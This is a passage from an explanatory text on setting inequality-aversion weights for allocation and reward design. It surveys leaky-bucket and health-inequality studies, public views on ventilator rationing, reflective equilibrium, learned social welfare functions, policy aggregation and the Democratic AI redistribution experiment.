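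Leaky-bucket studies of income usually find little aversion to inequality. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, tested students in Australia and Israel and found levels of aversion well below those economists typically use in work on taxation. A reply, *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets A Comment*, objects that the design forced the students to act as if they favoured inequality. According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, leaky-bucket experiments give values near zero, while studies in which people choose between whole income distributions give much higher ones.

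Policies imply values of ε too. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) used ε = 1, which the economist Partha Dasgupta criticised as too low. Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* describes Nathaniel Hendren's estimate of the leak when the US taxes people who earn at least $400,000 to fund a larger tax credit for low earners. The leak is 34 or 56 cents per dollar, depending on the research behind the estimate. If the recipient earns $20,000, a twentieth of the donor's income, anyone with ε above 0.14 should accept the smaller leak, and anyone above 0.27 should accept the larger one.

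Surveys about health produce much larger numbers. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 244 people. They told respondents that the richest fifth of the population could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62, then asked them to choose seven times between two programmes. Programme A added 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Programme B added 3 years for the richest fifth and initially 8 for the poorest, and only this last figure changed, falling with each choice.

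The median value of ε was 10.95, which gives a small health gain for the poorest fifth about 7 times the weight of the same gain for the richest. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, gave Americans nearly the same choices, with starting levels of 72 and 58 years. They found a median of 9.1, which again implies a weight of about 7. Both medians correspond to accepting a four-year loss for the richest group in return for a half-year gain for the poorest, a leak of 87.5%. The values of ε differ only because the two studies used different starting levels.

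With the gap penalty from the running example, one more unit adds 1 + λ to the score if it goes to the worse-off person and 1 − λ if it goes to the better-off one. A weight of 7 therefore means λ = 0.75, which selects Z = (5, 5). But copying ε directly into a reward would be risky, because the richest group in the English survey had only 19% more healthy years than the poorest. When one person has twice as much as the other, the same ε gives a weight of almost 2,000, which is close to maximin.

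The choice of health measure also affects the weight. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* finds that, at ε = 10, the weight on the most deprived group ranges from 4.8 to 21.7 depending on the measure.

Estimates also vary widely between studies. Of the 15 UK studies in the systematic review *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The highest estimate of ε was 28.9, which implies a weight of about 166. Robson and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect face-to-face interviews, in which people may want to appear fair. Their own respondents answered online, after watching a video encouraging them to think carefully.

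These differences can change a decision. Robson and colleagues give the example of a fixed budget for reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminders for everyone would gain 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, and reminders aimed at deprived areas would gain 3,850. The targeted programme is the better choice if ε exceeds 8, as the English median does. One study in the UK review, which compared neutrally labelled groups instead of rich and poor, put ε between 5.8 and 7.6. At those values, reminders for everyone are the better choice.

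### Public views on rationing

People give different answers when they choose between patients. For *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, Huseynov, Palma and Nayga (2020) surveyed 586 US residents online on 6 April 2020. Respondents divided 100 ventilators among ten age groups of patients with similarly severe symptoms. To encourage sincere answers, the researchers told respondents that government officials would see the results.

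An equal split would have given each age group 10 ventilators. On average, respondents gave more to every group under 40 and fewer to people aged 60 or over. They gave about 10 to their own age group, and even older respondents favoured the young, so simple self-interest does not explain the pattern. The researchers did not specify each patient's chance of survival, so some respondents may have favoured younger patients because they expected more of them to recover, and others because they thought the young had a stronger claim. The sample was also 60% male, with an average age of 37.

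Savulescu reports similar preferences from several surveys. People preferred to save patients who were younger, had a better chance of survival, would live longer or needed the resource for less time. They were willing to take a ventilator from a patient with a poor prognosis and give it to one with a better prognosis. Significantly more people chose a coin toss only when the patients were very similar, for example with survival chances of 49% and 51%.

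The public therefore appears strongly egalitarian when it compares social classes and closer to utilitarian when it compares patients. One explanation is that people see the health gap between rich and poor as an injustice, but not the gap between a good and a bad prognosis. If a ventilator system uses a weight from a survey about lifetime health, that weight may not represent what the same people think about triage.

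### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu proposes revising public preferences and ethical theory in light of each other. The proposal adapts Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. In the collective version, researchers gather the public's judgements through surveys, interviews or citizens' juries, then compare them with several theories. Where a judgement and a theory conflict, they look for reasons to change one or the other.

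In one of Savulescu's cases, a rescue boat can reach either one sailor or five others before a storm hits. The philosopher John Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance. Utilitarianism favours saving the five. So does a simple form of contractualism, because someone who did not know which of the six they would be has a 5/6 chance of survival if the boat goes to the five, but only 1/2 if a coin decides. In a survey of 109 people, 107 chose to save the five. Savulescu concludes that saving the greater number is the more plausible policy.

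Age is a harder case. Suppose a hospital can save a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, and either would live another 20 years. The public favours the younger patient, but utilitarianism does not distinguish between them. Savulescu suggests that the younger person may deserve more because they have had less life so far. Respondents also preferred to save people without disabilities, but Savulescu sees a strong case for equal consideration of people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, because they report equal happiness once they have adapted.

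For allocating ventilators, Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson make the chance of survival and the expected length of treatment a compulsory first step. Later, optional steps can include a lottery, age or historical injustice. This procedure ranks the values, so it does not produce a number that a designer could use as λ.

The agreement between theories is also weaker evidence than it seems. A chooser with an equal chance of being each sailor is the device Harsanyi used to argue for utilitarianism, so the two theories' agreement is unsurprising. Savulescu also acknowledges that it is unclear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition.

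In the US health survey, the result depends heavily on that decision. Shimamoto and colleagues had usable answers from only 440 of 965 respondents. Of these, 144 favoured the richer group even when the alternative would have brought at least as much total health, which none of the theories discussed here supports. Another 180 were willing to hold back the richer group without helping the poorer one, and most of them chose a programme that left both groups worse off. With all 440 included, the median ε is 9.1. If we exclude only the 144, the median respondent is among the 180, and no value of ε fits. If we exclude the 180 as well, the median falls to between 4.5 and 6.2, below the threshold in the screening example.

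### Learning a weight from decisions

Officials who cannot state a weight may still reveal one through their decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate a power mean from such evidence. The input can be allocations with a welfare score for each, or pairs of allocations with the one the decision-maker preferred marked.

In the running example, a decision-maker who prefers Y to X must have p below 0.62, and one who also prefers Y to Z must have p above −1.49. Further choices narrow the range. Real choices contain errors, and people make more of them when the options are close, so Pardeshi and colleagues model the probability of choosing u over v as

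$$P(u \text{ over } v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau\,[\ln M_p(u) - \ln M_p(v)]}}$$

where τ measures how consistent the decision-maker is. With Nash welfare (p = 0) and τ = 10, the model predicts that the decision-maker will choose Y over X 84% of the time, and Y over Z only 64% of the time.

The method can also estimate how much weight the decision-maker gives each person, but this requires more data. With d people, the number of comparisons needed grows with log d if the individual weights are known and with d log d if they must be estimated.

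Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from a US non-profit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues then chose a value of p and random weights for the stakeholders, used these to generate noisy comparisons, and tried to recover p and the weights from the comparisons. With more data and less noise, the estimated weights came closer to the true ones. Estimates of p were less stable when p was negative, possibly because changing p then has less effect on the predicted choices. This is a drawback for fairness because negative values represent strong concern for the worst-off.

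The experiment used no real officials' decisions, so it shows that the method can recover a weight if one exists, but not that officials have one. A good fit also would not show that the weight was right, because if past officials neglected a district, a system that learned from their decisions could neglect it too.

### Aggregating rankings of policies

Another approach, in *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), avoids comparing benefits between people by using only each person's ranking of policies. When researchers infer rewards from behaviour, they cannot determine the scale. The scale matters because doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest sum, without changing which policy is best for that person.

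If the two people in the running example rank the options by their own benefit, the first prefers X, then Y, then Z, and the second has the opposite order. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, produces a three-way tie. A rule that compares options by the lowest rank each receives selects Y, the only option that neither person puts last.

A learning problem can have infinitely many policies, so people cannot list them in order. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so that all possible policies form a geometric shape. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that are no better for that person. The *max-quantile* rule chooses a policy that makes the lowest rank any person gives it as high as possible. There is always a policy that ranks at least 1/e, or about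 37%, for everyone.

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. Ten people each cared about a random set of warehouses, and the scale of their penalties also varied at random. Before measuring the results, the researchers rescaled each person's return to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini coefficient | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.202 | 0.574 |
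| Leximin | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The ranking rules did better on both measures, but the test favours them because the differences in scale were arbitrary. If one person really suffered four times as much as another from an incident, a rule that uses only rankings would not account for the difference. The volumes also depend on how the designer describes the problem. For example, listing the same action twice under different names would change them.

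### Training a rule to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to find a redistribution rule that people would vote for. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divided it. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

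The researchers compared the system's rule with three others. If the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each contribute both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

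Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible, tested it on new players and used the new data to improve the simulation. In the final tests, people played under two rules for real money and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the system's rule |
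|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Human referees trained to win votes | 62.4% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The winning rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. But across the games in which the poor players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47.4% of the votes when matched against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from half.

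The rule trained on simulated self-interested players shows why real people's reactions matter. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the poor majority. When real people played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less.

### Majorities, framing and the weight of a vote

A majority can choose an allocation that is worse on both goals. If three people vote between (6, 6, 0) and (5, 5, 5), two of them get more from the first, although it has a smaller total and leaves the third with nothing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority. Patients with a rare disease and members of a small ethnic group, however, are minorities. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, as many countries do in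 law. A floor for every group would provide such protection, but something other than the same vote would have to set its level.

Framing is a particular problem for surveys. *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007) found that estimates of inequality aversion varied greatly with the wording of the question. The answers still predicted people's opinions on taxes and welfare, so they were not just noise. A sensible response is to use several framings and check whether the decision changes. If one policy is best at every ε from 5 to 30, the disagreement between surveys does not matter. If the best policy changes at ε = 8, officials should know that the evidence does not settle the choice.

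The hardest problem is that combining people's views on a weight already requires deciding how much each person's view counts. *Optimal Voting* (2026) evaluates voting rules by the power-mean welfare they produce, so the best rule can depend on p, the number a vote might be meant to settle. Learning methods have the same gap. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each person who gives feedback, but it does not learn the weights between these people from that feedback and instead offers a range of policies.

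One reply is that equal votes do not need to follow from a welfare function. People who disagree about how to distribute ventilators can still accept one vote each as a fair way to settle the disagreement. But accepting equal votes does not determine who should have a vote or what information voters should have. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) add in *Deep mechanism design* that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

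These objections count against letting any one group set the weight alone and suggest how to divide the work. Ethical argument can rule out answers such as levelling down, surveys can show which weights have public support, and affected people can point out harms that the reward does not measure. An accountable official should then choose the weight and publish the reasons, along with what each group would receive under other weights.
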